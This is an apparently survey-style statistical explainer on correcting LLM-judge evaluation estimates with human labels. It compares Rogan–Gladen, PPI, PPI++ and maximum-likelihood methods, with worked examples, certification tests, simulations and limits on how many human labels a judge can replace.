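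The simplest 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.13 to 0.36. Lee and colleagues use a version that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014, which works better in small samples. It adds one imaginary flagged response and one imaginary passed response to each labelled group, the failures and the acceptable responses, so the TPR becomes 17/22 instead of 16/20 and the FPR becomes 13/82 instead of 12/80. It also adds about 1.9 flags and 1.9 passes to the judge-only set, recalculates the estimate and its variance, and moves the centre slightly to allow for the uncertainty in the denominator. Finally, it cuts the interval off at 0 and 1. In the running example the result is 0.13 to 0.38.

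The imaginary responses matter most when the judge makes no mistakes on a small group. If it catches 5 failures out of 5, the estimated TPR is 1 and the ordinary formula gives a variance of zero, as if the judge were known to catch every failure. With the adjustment, the estimated TPR becomes 6/7 and the interval includes some uncertainty about the true rate.

Unlike PPI, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a small bias even when every assumption holds, because it divides by an estimated J. By Lee and colleagues' approximation, the bias in the running example is about 0.002, negligible next to a standard error of 0.060.

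### Simulations and Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues tested the corrected interval on a simulated judge that catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable responses. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 test items with judge labels and 200 calibration items with both judge and human labels. They tried 21 failure rates from 0 to 1 and repeated each setting 10,000 times. The corrected 95% interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every failure rate, including those where the naive interval almost always missed it. The result was the same for three other pairs of error rates, with J as low as 0.4, and for a larger calibration set of 500 items.

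These simulations are more favourable than most real projects. The 200 calibration items always included 100 failures and 100 acceptable responses. A team that labels at random would need to grade about 500 responses to find 100 failures at a failure rate of 20%, and about 5,000 at a rate of 2%. The simulations show that the interval works with 100 labelled failures, but a team with 100 labels in total may have 20 failures or two. (Lee and colleagues also propose choosing the mix of labels adaptively, which a later section discusses.)

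They then used data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots, to estimate how often each of six models wins. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. In each of 100 random splits, they used a tenth of the human-labelled comparisons for calibration and the rest as test data.

| Model | Win rate from human labels | Coverage of 95% interval | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|---|
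| GPT-4 | 0.850 | 97% | 0.210 |
| Claude-v1 | 0.786 | 95% | 0.262 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.621 | 99% | 0.178 |
| Alpaca-13B | 0.358 | 96% | 0.193 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 0.300 | 97% | 0.256 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.209 | 99% | 0.267 |

Coverage was at or above the intended level for every model, although the estimate from 100 splits is accurate only to within a few percentage points. But the intervals are wide. Those for GPT-4 and Claude-v1 are each more than three times as wide as the 0.064 difference between the two models.

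That width affects rankings. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw win rates put all six models in the right order in 86% of splits, and the corrected ones did so in only 46%. When Lee and colleagues used 40% of the data for calibration, the corrected win rates gave the right order more often than the raw ones, 75% of the time against 61%. Even with the small calibration set, the correction helped two judges whose raw rankings were less reliable, raising the share of correct rankings from 0% to 37% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 7% to 40% for Claude-Haiku-4.5. Correcting the judge improves a ranking only if the bias it removes is larger than the noise it adds, and GPT-4.1's biases barely affected the order of these models.

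The same method works for more than two categories. The TPR and FPR become a table of the chances of each judge score given each human score, and inverting that table lets us solve for the true shares. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that scored 1,000 papers on a six-point scale and avoided extreme scores. On average, it gave 312 papers a "weak accept", when the true number was 250. Correcting the count with 200 calibration papers brought the average down to 265 but made the estimate much less stable. The corrected count had a standard error of 11.8 over 10 repetitions, so in a single run it would typically vary by about 37 papers, compared with about 8 for the raw count.

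### Adding the failure rate in the labelled set

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labelled set only to estimate the TPR and FPR. It does not separately use the 20% failure rate among the 100 randomly chosen responses. If people had labelled 50 failures and 50 acceptable responses and found the same TPR and FPR, the estimate would still be 0.246.

Joint maximum likelihood uses that information too. The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability that they would produce the observed data, and the method chooses the values with the highest likelihood. Chen and colleagues write out the probabilities. A labelled response is a flagged failure with probability θ·TPR, a missed failure with probability θ(1 − TPR), a false alarm with probability (1 − θ)FPR, and a correct pass with probability (1 − θ)(1 − FPR). A judge-only response is a flag with probability p = FPR + J·θ. Multiplying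 these over all 2,100 responses in the running example and grouping the factors gives

L = θ²⁰(1 − θ)⁸⁰ × TPR¹⁶(1 − TPR)⁴ × FPR¹²(1 − FPR)⁶⁸ × p⁶²⁰(1 − p)¹³⁸⁰.

The factor θ²⁰(1 − θ)⁸⁰ is the evidence from the human labels about the failure rate. Without it, the likelihood would be highest at TPR = 0.80, FPR = 0.15 and p = 0.31, which is the Rogan–Gladen solution. With it, the fit is a compromise between the 20% failure rate in the labelled set and the 24.6% that the flags imply. The likelihood is then highest at θ = 0.215, TPR = 0.82 and FPR = 0.17. Slightly higher values of TPR and FPR explain some of the extra flags in the judge-only set, so the estimated failure rate rises less far above 20%.

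This estimate is the same as the one from PPI++, and the next section explains why. Chen and colleagues describe a numerical search for the maximum, but yes-or-no labels make the search unnecessary. Replacing each verdict with the human failure rate for that verdict, as in the previous section, gives exactly the same θ.

The extra factor is valid only if people labelled a random sample. If a team deliberately collected 50 failures and 50 acceptable responses, the 50% failure rate in the labelled set would reflect only that choice, so the team would have to leave the factor out.

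### Certifying that the failure rate is below a limit

Before releasing a model, a developer may only need to know whether its failure rate is below some limit α. Feng and colleagues developed a test for this, which certifies the model only if the data would be surprising were the failure rate at or above α. The test is designed to certify unsafe models at most 5% of the time. Its power is the chance that it certifies a safe model.

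Suppose the limit is 30%. The developer first estimates the TPR and FPR from the human labels, then translates the limit into a flag rate. With the running example's judge, a system that fails exactly 30% of the time would produce flags at a rate of

α′ = FPR + J·α = 0.15 + 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.345.

A flag rate just below 0.345 isn't enough, because it could be due to sampling noise or to errors in the estimated TPR and FPR. The test therefore subtracts a margin of 1.645 standard errors, using

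SE = √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀].

These are the same three sources of uncertainty as in the Rogan–Gladen interval, with the limit α in place of the estimated failure rate. The test compares flag rates, so it does not divide by J, but a low J still makes safe and unsafe systems harder to tell apart by bringing their flag rates closer together. Here the standard error is 0.040 and the threshold is 0.345 − 0.066 = 0.279. The judge flagged 31% of the responses, so the test does not certify the system.

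The human labels alone would be enough to certify it. With 100 labels and a limit of 30%, the usual one-sided test requires an observed failure rate below about 22%, and people found 20%. With these data, the lowest limit the noisy test could certify is about 35%, compared with about 27% for both the human-only test and PPI++.

The test has more trouble with strict limits. Suppose the developer uses the same judge and estimated error rates to test a new version that never fails. The judge would wrongly flag about 15% of its responses. To be certified as failing less than 5% of the time, the new version would need a flag rate below about 12%, so it would almost certainly not pass. With these labels, the test could not reliably certify any limit below about 10%, even for a perfect system. People could certify the 5% limit directly by checking 59 randomly chosen responses and finding no failures.

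Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when their test has more power than the human-only one. In large samples it requires

J² > [α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/θ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)].

For the running example's judge, with a limit of 30% and a true failure rate of 20%, the right-hand side is 0.94 and J² is only 0.42. As the model gets safer, meeting the condition requires a better judge.

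### How the test performed

Feng and colleagues first ran simulations with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a limit of 25%. They then used three public datasets, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. Small language models classified texts from Jigsaw (toxic comments) and Hate Speech Offensive (tweets), and a larger model judged whether each classification was right. A wrong classification counted as a failure. On SafeRLHF, the judges decided whether responses from Alpaca-7B were unsafe.

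The tests wrongly certified models about as rarely as intended. The noisy test had much more power than the human-only test when the judge was good, but lost this advantage with weaker judges. In simulations with a TPR of 0.95, it easily beat the human-only test at an FPR of 0.05 and did no better or worse at an FPR of 0.50. PPI and its variants usually had more power than the noisy test, especially with poor judges, though some variants lost their lead when the judge was very good.

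No practical method matched a version of the noisy test that was given the judge's true TPR and FPR. In the running example, knowing both rates exactly would reduce the standard error of the Rogan–Gladen estimate from 0.060 to 0.016. The human-only estimate would need more than 600 labels to be that precise. Most of the gap between the practical methods and this version comes from not knowing the error rates, and a developer can reduce that part only by collecting more labels or using outside knowledge about the judge. Feng and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that modelling the judge could improve PPI too.

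In response to the results for PPI, they say they accept lower power in exchange for diagnosis. They illustrate the benefit on Jigsaw by comparing single prompts with a combined judge that flags a response only if two prompted judges both flag it. They report that the combined judge had a higher TPR, a lower FPR and more power than the single prompts. A lower FPR is expected when both judges must flag a response. But on the same responses, this rule can never catch more failures than either judge alone, so the higher TPR must have some other cause, such as sampling noise or a difference in the setup.

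This diagnosis is useful, but getting it doesn't require the less powerful test. The same 100 human labels give the TPR and FPR whichever method the developer uses to estimate θ, so the developer can report both rates and still certify the model with PPI++. The case for estimating θ with the error-rate model is stronger when the developer has reliable outside knowledge of the rates, or when the labels come from data with a different failure rate.

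### Does the test control errors in small samples?

Feng and colleagues claim "finite-sample Type-I error control", meaning that the chance of certifying an unsafe model stays below 5% for any number of labels. Their theorem proves only that this chance is at most 5% plus a remainder proportional to 1/√n + 1/√m₁ + 1/√m₀. In the running example the sum is 0.36, which is then multiplied by an unspecified constant. The remainder arises because the test uses a normal approximation, which becomes accurate only as the samples grow. The error rate therefore approaches 5% in large samples, but the theorem does not guarantee 5% with 20 labelled failures. The simulations are better evidence that the test works at moderate failure rates with 100 labels.

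The theorem is also worded as if it holds for each labelled set, although the proof averages over the errors in the estimated TPR and FPR. An unlucky labelled set can produce a wrong certification with high confidence, as in one of the paper's examples. A classifier on the hate speech dataset was wrong 41% of the time, above the 30% limit. In a labelled set of 25 tweets, the judge flagged all 8 of the classifier's errors and 9 of its 17 correct answers, for an estimated TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.53. Based on these estimates, a classifier at the limit should have a flag rate of 0.67. The flag rate on the judge-only set was 0.447, so the test certified the classifier.

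The Rogan–Gladen formula would have revealed the problem. It gives a failure rate of (0.447 − 0.529)/0.471, or about −17%. The judge flagged far fewer responses than the estimated FPR alone would produce, so something was wrong with the estimated error rates. The test lacks this check because any low flag rate counts as evidence of safety. A developer who uses the test should also calculate the Rogan–Gladen estimate, and should not certify a model if that estimate is clearly negative.

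The threshold can also leave out uncertainty altogether. In three of the paper's four worked examples, the estimated TPR is 1, so the formula gives it a variance of zero. In one of these, the estimated FPR is also 0, based on 3 failures and 22 correct answers, and the formula treats the judge as known to be perfect. An estimated TPR of 1 is likely whenever labelled failures are scarce. A judge with a true TPR of 0.80 has a 33% chance of catching all of 5 labelled failures. The effect is less visible in the published standard errors because they match the formula only if the number of judge labels is 25, the size of the labelled set. With thousands of judge labels, the margin in the wrongly certified example would have been about a third smaller, making the wrong answer look more certain.

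For very small labelled sets and rare failures, Feng and colleagues suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds, which use exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Epidemiologists faced the same difficulty early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people were infected and nobody knew the tests' error rates precisely. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2023, *Journal of Applied Statistics*) warned that large-sample intervals and the conventional bootstrap may be invalid in that situation, and proposed intervals that are valid at any sample size.

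## Which approach is more precise with the same labels

In large samples, modelling the judge's errors is no more precise than treating the judge as a black box, because joint maximum likelihood, the most precise of the error-rate methods, gives the same estimate and standard error as the black-box method PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than either because it ignores part of the evidence in the human labels. The same limit on how many human labels a judge can replace applies to all of these methods, and it is low for most judges tested so far.

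### One formula for four estimates

The Rogan–Gladen estimate looks unlike PPI, but a line of algebra puts it in the same form. In the labelled set, the flag rate equals FPR plus J times the human failure rate, or 0.28 = 0.15 + 0.65 × 0.20. This holds exactly, because all four numbers come from the same 100 responses. Solving it for FPR and substituting the result into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives

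(v̄ₙ − FPR)/J = h̄ₘ + (v̄ₙ − v̄ₘ)/J.

This is the PPI++ formula with a weight of λ = 1/J. All four estimates therefore start from the human-only figure of 0.20 and add some multiple of the three-point gap between the judge's two flag rates:

| Estimate | Weight on the gap | Value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| PPI++ | 0.49 | 0.215 | 0.033 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.23 | 0.041 |
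| Rogan–Gladen | 1.54 | 0.246 | 0.060 |

The Rogan–Gladen weight would be right if the whole gap came from a real difference in failure rate between the two sets. A three-point gap would then mean 3/0.65 ≈ 4.6 points more failures. But both sets are random samples from one pool, and chance alone easily produces a gap of this size. PPI++ allows for that and moves the estimate by only 1.5 points. (When the two sets really do differ, the comparison changes, as the section on reusing labels explains.)

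The same formula gives the ranking of the methods, because the variance is a quadratic in λ with its minimum at the best weight, λ*. That weight is the difference between two probabilities, μ(1) − μ(0), multiplied by n/(m + n), so it can't exceed 1. For any judge better than chance, 1/J is at least 1. PPI++ uses λ*, PPI uses 1 and Rogan–Gladen uses 1/J, so the weights move further from the minimum and the variance rises in that order. Estimating J for the Rogan–Gladen weight doesn't affect the large-sample variance, because the gap that the weight multiplies is zero on average.

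Chen and colleagues prove the same ranking by comparing the variance formulas directly. PPI and Rogan–Gladen tie only if the judge is perfect. The proof assumes that J is positive, and the ranking can fail otherwise. For example, if a judge flagged every acceptable response and no failures, J would be −1. Rogan–Gladen would then recover the failure rate almost exactly, while PPI would do worse than the human labels alone. PPI++ would also work well, because it would give this judge a negative weight.

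### Why the error model assumes nothing extra

For yes-or-no labels, joint maximum likelihood doesn't need stronger assumptions than PPI++, even though it describes the judge with a TPR and an FPR. A human label and a verdict can combine in four ways, and the four probabilities must add up to 1, so the three numbers θ, TPR and FPR can describe any joint distribution. If the judge errs mostly on long answers, for example, its TPR and FPR are averages over long and short answers, and the model is still correct for the pool as a whole.

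We could equally well describe the data by the flag rate p and the human failure rates among flagged and passed responses, μ(1) and μ(0). In those terms the likelihood from the previous section splits into three separate factors:

L = p⁶⁴⁸(1 − p)¹⁴⁵² × μ(1)¹⁶(1 − μ(1))¹² × μ(0)⁴(1 − μ(0))⁶⁸.

Each factor of the likelihood is largest when its parameter equals the observed share, so p = 648/2,100 = 0.309, and μ(1) and μ(0) are 0.571 and 0.056, as in the regression estimator. The failure rate is therefore 0.215, as before. The fitted distribution is the same whichever parameters we use to describe it, so we can convert these values back to TPR = 0.309 × 0.571/0.215 ≈ 0.82 and FPR = 0.309 × 0.429/0.785 ≈ 0.17. Joint maximum likelihood is therefore the same as the regression estimator, which is also the same as PPI++ when there are two possible verdicts.

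The variance formulas of Chen and colleagues also show what Rogan–Gladen leaves out. In large samples,

1/Var(joint ML) = 1/Var(human-only) + 1/Var(Rogan–Gladen).

The joint maximum likelihood estimate is therefore an average of the human-only and Rogan–Gladen estimates, weighted by their precision. In the running example the weights are 68% and 32%, so the estimate is 0.68 × 0.20 + 0.32 × 0.246 = 0.215. The human-only estimate supplies direct evidence on θ that Rogan–Gladen does not use (see the previous section).

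Joint maximum likelihood matches the precision of PPI++, so the error model can do better only if the developer adds something to it, such as reliable limits on the two rates. In a lay summary of their paper, Chen and colleagues say PPI methods are "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of human labels. The exceptions include very small samples, which the next section covers.

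### Simulations

Chen and colleagues checked the theory on simulated datasets of 2,000 items. They varied the true rate from 0.1 to 0.9 and gave the judge a 60%, 70% or 80% chance of labelling each class correctly. An average of 20, 100 or 200 randomly chosen items had human labels. They ran each setting 1,000 times and computed 90% intervals.

When judges were equally accurate on both classes, the intervals for every corrected estimate had roughly the intended coverage. Rogan–Gladen intervals covered the true value too often when labels were few and the judge was weak, and the estimate itself was noticeably biased with 20 labels. The regression estimator and PPI++ had the shortest intervals, which were almost identical. Joint maximum likelihood had slightly wider intervals, with coverage closer to 90%.

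PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of PPI. The variance formulas predict a difference that large only when the true rate is near 10% or 90%. For a true rate of 50%, they predict intervals 11% to 25% narrower. With the 60% judge, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

These judges are weak, which is when the choice of method matters most. If a judge were right 95% of the time on both classes and half the responses failed, the formulas imply that the Rogan–Gladen interval would be only 11% wider than the PPI++ interval, and the PPI interval less than 3% wider.

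### Claude Opus 4 on Chatbot Arena

The same paper's test on human preferences used three match-ups from Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 comparisons in each. The quantity to estimate was how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to its opponent, so a "positive" here is a win for Claude. Chen and colleagues estimated the error rates of the two judges from a random tenth of the comparisons:

| Opponent | Claude's true win rate | Judge | TPR | FPR | J |
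|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.523 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.523 | GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.496 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.496 | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.451 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.451 | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

GPT-5.2 is the stronger model, but it appears to be the worse judge of the Gemini 2.5 Flash match-up. That difference may be due to chance, because with so few labels each value of J has a standard error of about 0.13. It is clearer that both judges often disagreed with people. In the Qwen3-235B match-up, neither judge's uncorrected interval ever contained the true win rate.

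Over 1,000 random splits, the three efficient methods (joint maximum likelihood, the regression estimator and PPI++) agreed closely with one another, as the theory predicts. Their intervals had close to 90% coverage and average widths of 0.27 to 0.30. Rogan–Gladen intervals contained the true value every time, but only because they averaged 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the possible range for a win rate, 0 to 1. The efficient methods didn't clearly beat the human labels alone, so it is unclear how much any correction could have gained.

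### How many human labels a judge is worth

The answer depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Its square is

ρ² = J²θ(1 − θ)/[p(1 − p)],

which is the share of the variation in human labels that the verdicts explain. As described earlier, the variance of PPI++ at its best weight is the human-only variance, θ(1 − θ)/m, multiplied by 1 − ρ²/(1 + m/n). A human-only study with M labels has variance θ(1 − θ)/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of human labels that would be just as precise without the judge:

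M = m/[1 − ρ²/(1 + m/n)].

As the number of judge labels grows, M approaches m/(1 − ρ²). In the running example, ρ² is 0.104²/(0.16 × 0.2016) = 0.335, so the 100 human labels can be worth at most about 100/(1 − 0.335) ≈ 150, compared with the 147 calculated earlier for 2,000 judge labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased estimate can beat this limit with the same data, whatever the sample size. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound on the variance of unbiased estimates and covers methods that use only the human labels and the judge's verdicts. A method could do better by accepting some bias, or by using the content of the responses to predict where the judge errs.

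Large gains require a very accurate judge. For 100 human labels to be worth 1,000, ρ² must reach 0.9. At a failure rate of 20%, the judge must correctly classify about 98.3% of failures and about 98.3% of acceptable responses. At a failure rate of 2%, both figures rise to about 99.8%. The running example's judge would have a ρ² of only 0.06 at that rate, making 100 human labels worth 106.

For the six combinations of match-up and judge on Chatbot Arena, the error rates in the table imply values of ρ² between 0.02 and 0.22. Using the judge was therefore equivalent to adding between one and ten human labels to the 41 to 49 in each split, and having to estimate λ reduces that gain. Other published gains are also modest. Dorner and colleagues report that earlier studies of PPI for model evaluation rarely raised the effective number of labels by more than 50% and never doubled it. A 2018 study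 found a gain of about 10% with the automatic text metrics of the time.

How often the judge agrees with people doesn't determine ρ². Dorner and colleagues prove that for any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%, a judge can have no average error and still save no labels. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time and the judge flags 1% of its responses at random. The judge agrees with people on 98% of responses and its flag rate is correct on average, but ρ² is zero. The flag rate is only useful to someone who already knows it is correct on average, and checking that takes as many human labels as measuring the failure rate directly.

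Youden's J is more informative. In the same paper, a bound stated in terms of the average of TPR and 1 − FPR amounts to

4θ(1 − θ)J² ≤ ρ² ≤ |J|.

For the running example, this puts ρ² between 0.27 and 0.65. In the experiments, the gain in labels was usually much closer to the value implied by the lower bound. A judge with J below 0.5 can never double the value of the human labels. If the J estimates are right, this limit applies to all six Chatbot Arena results above.

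### Judges no better than the model they grade

Developers most need help grading their newest model, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues show that in this situation the judge can save at most half of the human labels. Let a be the share of responses on which the judge agrees with people. The share of acceptable responses, 1 − θ, is the model's score. The theorem states that

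if 0.5 ≤ a ≤ 1 − θ, then ρ² ≤ 0.5,

so the gain 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most 2.

The condition a ≤ 1 − θ means that the judge disagrees with people at least as often as the model fails. Disagreements are false alarms plus missed failures, and the model's failures are caught failures plus missed failures. Missed failures are in both totals, so the condition holds exactly when the judge raises at least as many false alarms as it catches failures, which means that at least half of its flags are wrong.

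The human failure rate among flagged responses, μ(1), is at most one half. Because a must be at least 0.5, the rate among passed responses, μ(0), is at most one half too. A yes-or-no label with rate μ has variance μ(1 − μ), which is at least μ/2 when μ is at most one half. The variance that remains once we know the verdict, averaged over flagged and passed responses, is therefore at least θ/2. That is more than half of the original variance, θ(1 − θ), so the verdicts explain less than half of it.

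In the running example, 16 of the 28 flags are correct, so the theorem doesn't apply, but ρ² is still well below one half. With the same TPR and FPR, the theorem would apply at any failure rate below about 16%. When failures are rare, nearly every judge meets its condition. At a failure rate of 1%, a judge that catches 80% of failures meets it unless its FPR is below about 0.8%.

Describing this as a result about judges "no better than the model" can be misleading. If the task is to choose between two answers, and the judge grades by choosing one itself, its agreement with the true grades equals its accuracy at the task. With more than two possible answers, the judge and the model can choose different wrong answers, and the judge then correctly marks the model wrong. Its agreement is therefore higher than its accuracy, and a judge slightly weaker than the model may fall outside the theorem.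 A judge whose job is easier than the model's, such as one that compares a response with a reference answer, may also fall outside it.

Dorner and colleagues measured the correlation on three benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the judge answered each question itself and marked the model correct if their answers matched. The possible gain stayed below 2, often far below, except when the best models of 2024 judged LLaMA 2 7B, a much weaker model. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 compared chatbot responses in place of human experts, and the gain came close to 2 for some models but did not reach it.

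The limit therefore held in many cases where the judge was better than the model, although the theorem doesn't require it there. An extension of the theorem helps to explain this. If the judge's error rate is ε times the model's, the gain is at most 2/ε. A judge with half the model's error rate could make each human label worth at most four. In the running example, ε is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8, so the gain can be at most 2.5, and it is actually 1.5.

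A judge can also help much less than the theorem allows. Suppose the judge and the model both choose between two answers, and the model gets right every question the judge does, plus some others. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge has made the same mistake and marks the answer correct, so every answer it flags as wrong is actually right. Dorner and colleagues show that such a judge makes 100 human labels worth at most 112. Models often make the same mistakes, so a real judge may be closer to this case than its accuracy suggests.

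Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helps a little. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU with the probability that LLaMA 3.1 405B gave to the evaluated model's answer. The gain consistently increased but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. It slightly exceeded 2 for LLaMA 3 70B, which is about five points less accurate than the judge. Dorner and colleagues also prove a similar factor-of-two limit for PPI++ with such scores.

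The MMLU and TruthfulQA experiments are a narrow test, because the judge never examined the model's reasoning. A judge that can check a proof or run code might do much better. But more recent results from Choi and colleagues are similar. Only 6 of their 56 pairings of judge and model beat direct human grading after correction with estimated error rates.

### Why some judges appear to do worse than human labels alone

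Lee and colleagues consider a developer who can afford m human labels and could either use them to measure the judge's errors or simply grade m responses. Assuming unlimited judge labels, they work out when the judge is the better choice. If it has the same accuracy q on failures and acceptable responses, the failure rate must lie within

1/2 ± √[1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²)].

This condition can hold only if the accuracy q is at least about 0.854, and at that minimum it holds only for a failure rate of 50%. The range of failure rates widens to about 20% to 80% at q = 0.89 and about 6% to 94% at q = 0.95.

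Lee and colleagues then estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. Stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the required accuracy, but none reached it at any win rate. They conclude that human-only evaluation still has the lower variance on this benchmark. On AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot responses, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

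This condition applies to the Rogan–Gladen estimate, so it doesn't contradict the result that PPI++ never does worse than human labels alone in large samples. With unlimited judge labels, m human labels give the same precision under Rogan–Gladen as mρ²/(1 − ρ²) human labels would alone. Under PPI++, the equivalent number is m/(1 − ρ²). The difference is exactly m, because PPI++ also uses the m labels as direct evidence about the failure rate and Rogan–Gladen doesn't. A developer who labels a random sample can therefore use the same labels to measure both the judge and the system.

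The following table shows what 100 human labels are worth with unlimited judge labels, according to the large-sample formulas:

| Judge and failure rate | ρ² | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accurate on both classes, θ = 50% | 0.04 | 4 | 63 | 104 |
| 80% accurate, θ = 50% | 0.36 | 56 | 125 | 156 |
| 85.4% accurate, θ = 50% | 0.50 | 100 | 171 | 200 |
| 95% accurate, θ = 50% | 0.81 | 426 | 500 | 526 |
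| Running example, θ = 20% | 0.34 | 50 | 104 | 150 |
| Same TPR and FPR, θ = 2% | 0.06 | 6 | 15 | 106 |

Rogan–Gladen is more precise than the human labels alone exactly when ρ² is above one half. At one half, PPI++ matches the precision of twice as many human labels. The condition from Lee and colleagues and the theorem from Dorner and colleagues therefore concern the same threshold. With a judge below that threshold, PPI++ can still reduce the number of human labels needed, but by less than half.

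From this we can also infer that at most 6 of Choi and colleagues' 56 pairings had a ρ² above one half, so PPI++ would save fewer than half of the human labels in at least 50 of them. Correcting Claude Sonnet 5's grades of GPT-5.5 through estimated error rates took four times as many human labels as direct grading. That implies a ρ² of at most 0.2, so with PPI++, 100 human labels combined with the same grades might give the precision of up to 125 human labels alone. The judge is not much use with either method, although PPI++ turns a large loss into a small gain.

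### Planning the number of human labels

The same formula can tell a developer how many responses to label. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from T, the number of human labels a study would need without a judge. If the judge grades N responses in total and people grade a random m of them, the study reaches the same precision when

m = N(1 − ρ²)/(N/T − ρ²).

Kim derives this from the missing-data estimator that PPI descends from, but for a simple random sample it is the formula for effective labels solved for m. As N grows, m falls towards a lower limit of T(1 − ρ²).

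In Kim's example, a study would need 200 human labels without a judge, and ρ² is 0.7. With 400 judged responses it needs about 92 human labels, and with 2,000 it needs 65. It needs at least 60 however many responses are judged. More judge labels help little if the judge is poor. For a study that would need 100 human labels without a judge, going from 200 to 400 judged responses lowers the requirement from 33 to 25 if ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if ρ² is 0.1.

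To halve the width of the human-only interval, the developer in the running example would need 400 human labels without the judge, or about 284 with the judge's verdicts on all 2,100 responses. Judging ten times as many responses would lower that number only to 268.

The weak point of such a plan is ρ², which has to be estimated from a pilot study. With the 100 labels in the running example, a 95% interval for ρ² runs from about 0.16 to 0.58, so the number of labels required could be anywhere from 190 to 350. It is safer to plan with a ρ² near the low end of its interval. The pilot should also use the same kind of judgement as the main study. Kim cites research on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs varied from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the responses (1 is perfect agreement).

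For comparing two systems, the relevant correlation is instead between the differences in their human scores and the differences in their metric scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, study this in machine translation, where people and an automatic metric score two systems' translations of the same texts. With many metric scores, the share of human labels saved is approximately the square of this correlation, so a squared correlation of 0.4 means about 40% fewer human labels for the same precision. They rank metrics by averaging the squared correlation over all pairs of systems, and in resampling experiments this average closely tracked the labels actually saved.

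A judge can do well on one of these correlations and badly on the other. If it is too harsh on difficult texts for both systems, much of that error cancels in the difference. But a judge that can tell good translations from terrible ones may still miss the small differences between two strong systems. A developer choosing between two systems should therefore measure ρ² on the differences. Dorner and colleagues add that choosing the weights separately for each comparison can improve precision further, but a system's estimated score may then change from one comparison to another. With three or more systems, the results could rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

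## What goes wrong with only tens of human labels

The rankings in the previous section come from large-sample formulas, which ignore error in the other quantities the analyst must estimate to get θ. These include the weight λ in PPI++ and J in the Rogan–Gladen formula. The error in either is usually negligible with a thousand human labels, but with 20 or 50 it can cancel out the entire benefit of using the judge.

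### The price of learning λ

The PPI++ paper claims that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". This holds as the number of human labels grows, and Mani and colleagues worked out what happens when there are few. The best weight to give the judge's verdicts depends on their covariance with the human labels, which can be estimated only from the labelled set. The analyst therefore uses the same few labels to estimate the failure rate and to choose the weight. If the judge is worthless, the best weight is zero, but the estimated weight is rarely zero, and any other value adds noise to the estimated failure rate.

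Mani and colleagues derive an exact variance for PPI++ with cross-fitting. The analyst splits the labelled set in half, estimates λ on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. For yes-or-no verdicts and unlimited judge labels, the variance is

θ(1 − θ)/m − C²/(mV) + E[(Ĉ − C)²]/(mV) + 2C²(1 − 2p)²/(m²V²),

where V = p(1 − p) is the variance of the verdicts, C is their true covariance with the human labels, and Ĉ is the estimate of C from m/2 labels. The first term is the human-only variance and the second is the gain from the judge. The third is the loss from misestimating the covariance. The last arises because each half helps to produce both results. The gain shrinks in proportion to 1/m and the two losses in proportion to 1/m², so large-sample theory drops the losses.

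If the running example's estimates are the true values, the four terms with 100 human labels are 0.00160 − 0.00054 + 0.00005 + 0.00001 = 0.00112. The losses (the last two terms) cancel about a tenth of the gain (the second term). With 20 labels, the terms are 0.0080 − 0.0027 + 0.0013 + 0.0003 = 0.0069, and the losses cancel more than half of the gain.

If the expected squared error of Ĉ is larger than C², cross-fitted PPI++ is less precise than the human labels alone. When labels and predictions follow a normal distribution, this becomes a simple rule. PPI++ helps only if the correlation ρ, ignoring its sign, is above 1/√(m − 2) when the whole labelled set serves both purposes, or above 1/√(m/2 − 2) with cross-fitting:

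| Human labels | Minimum ρ, one sample | Minimum ρ, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Mani and colleagues point out that the one-sample threshold matches a result Lavenberg and Welch published in 1981 for the same kind of adjustment in computer simulations.

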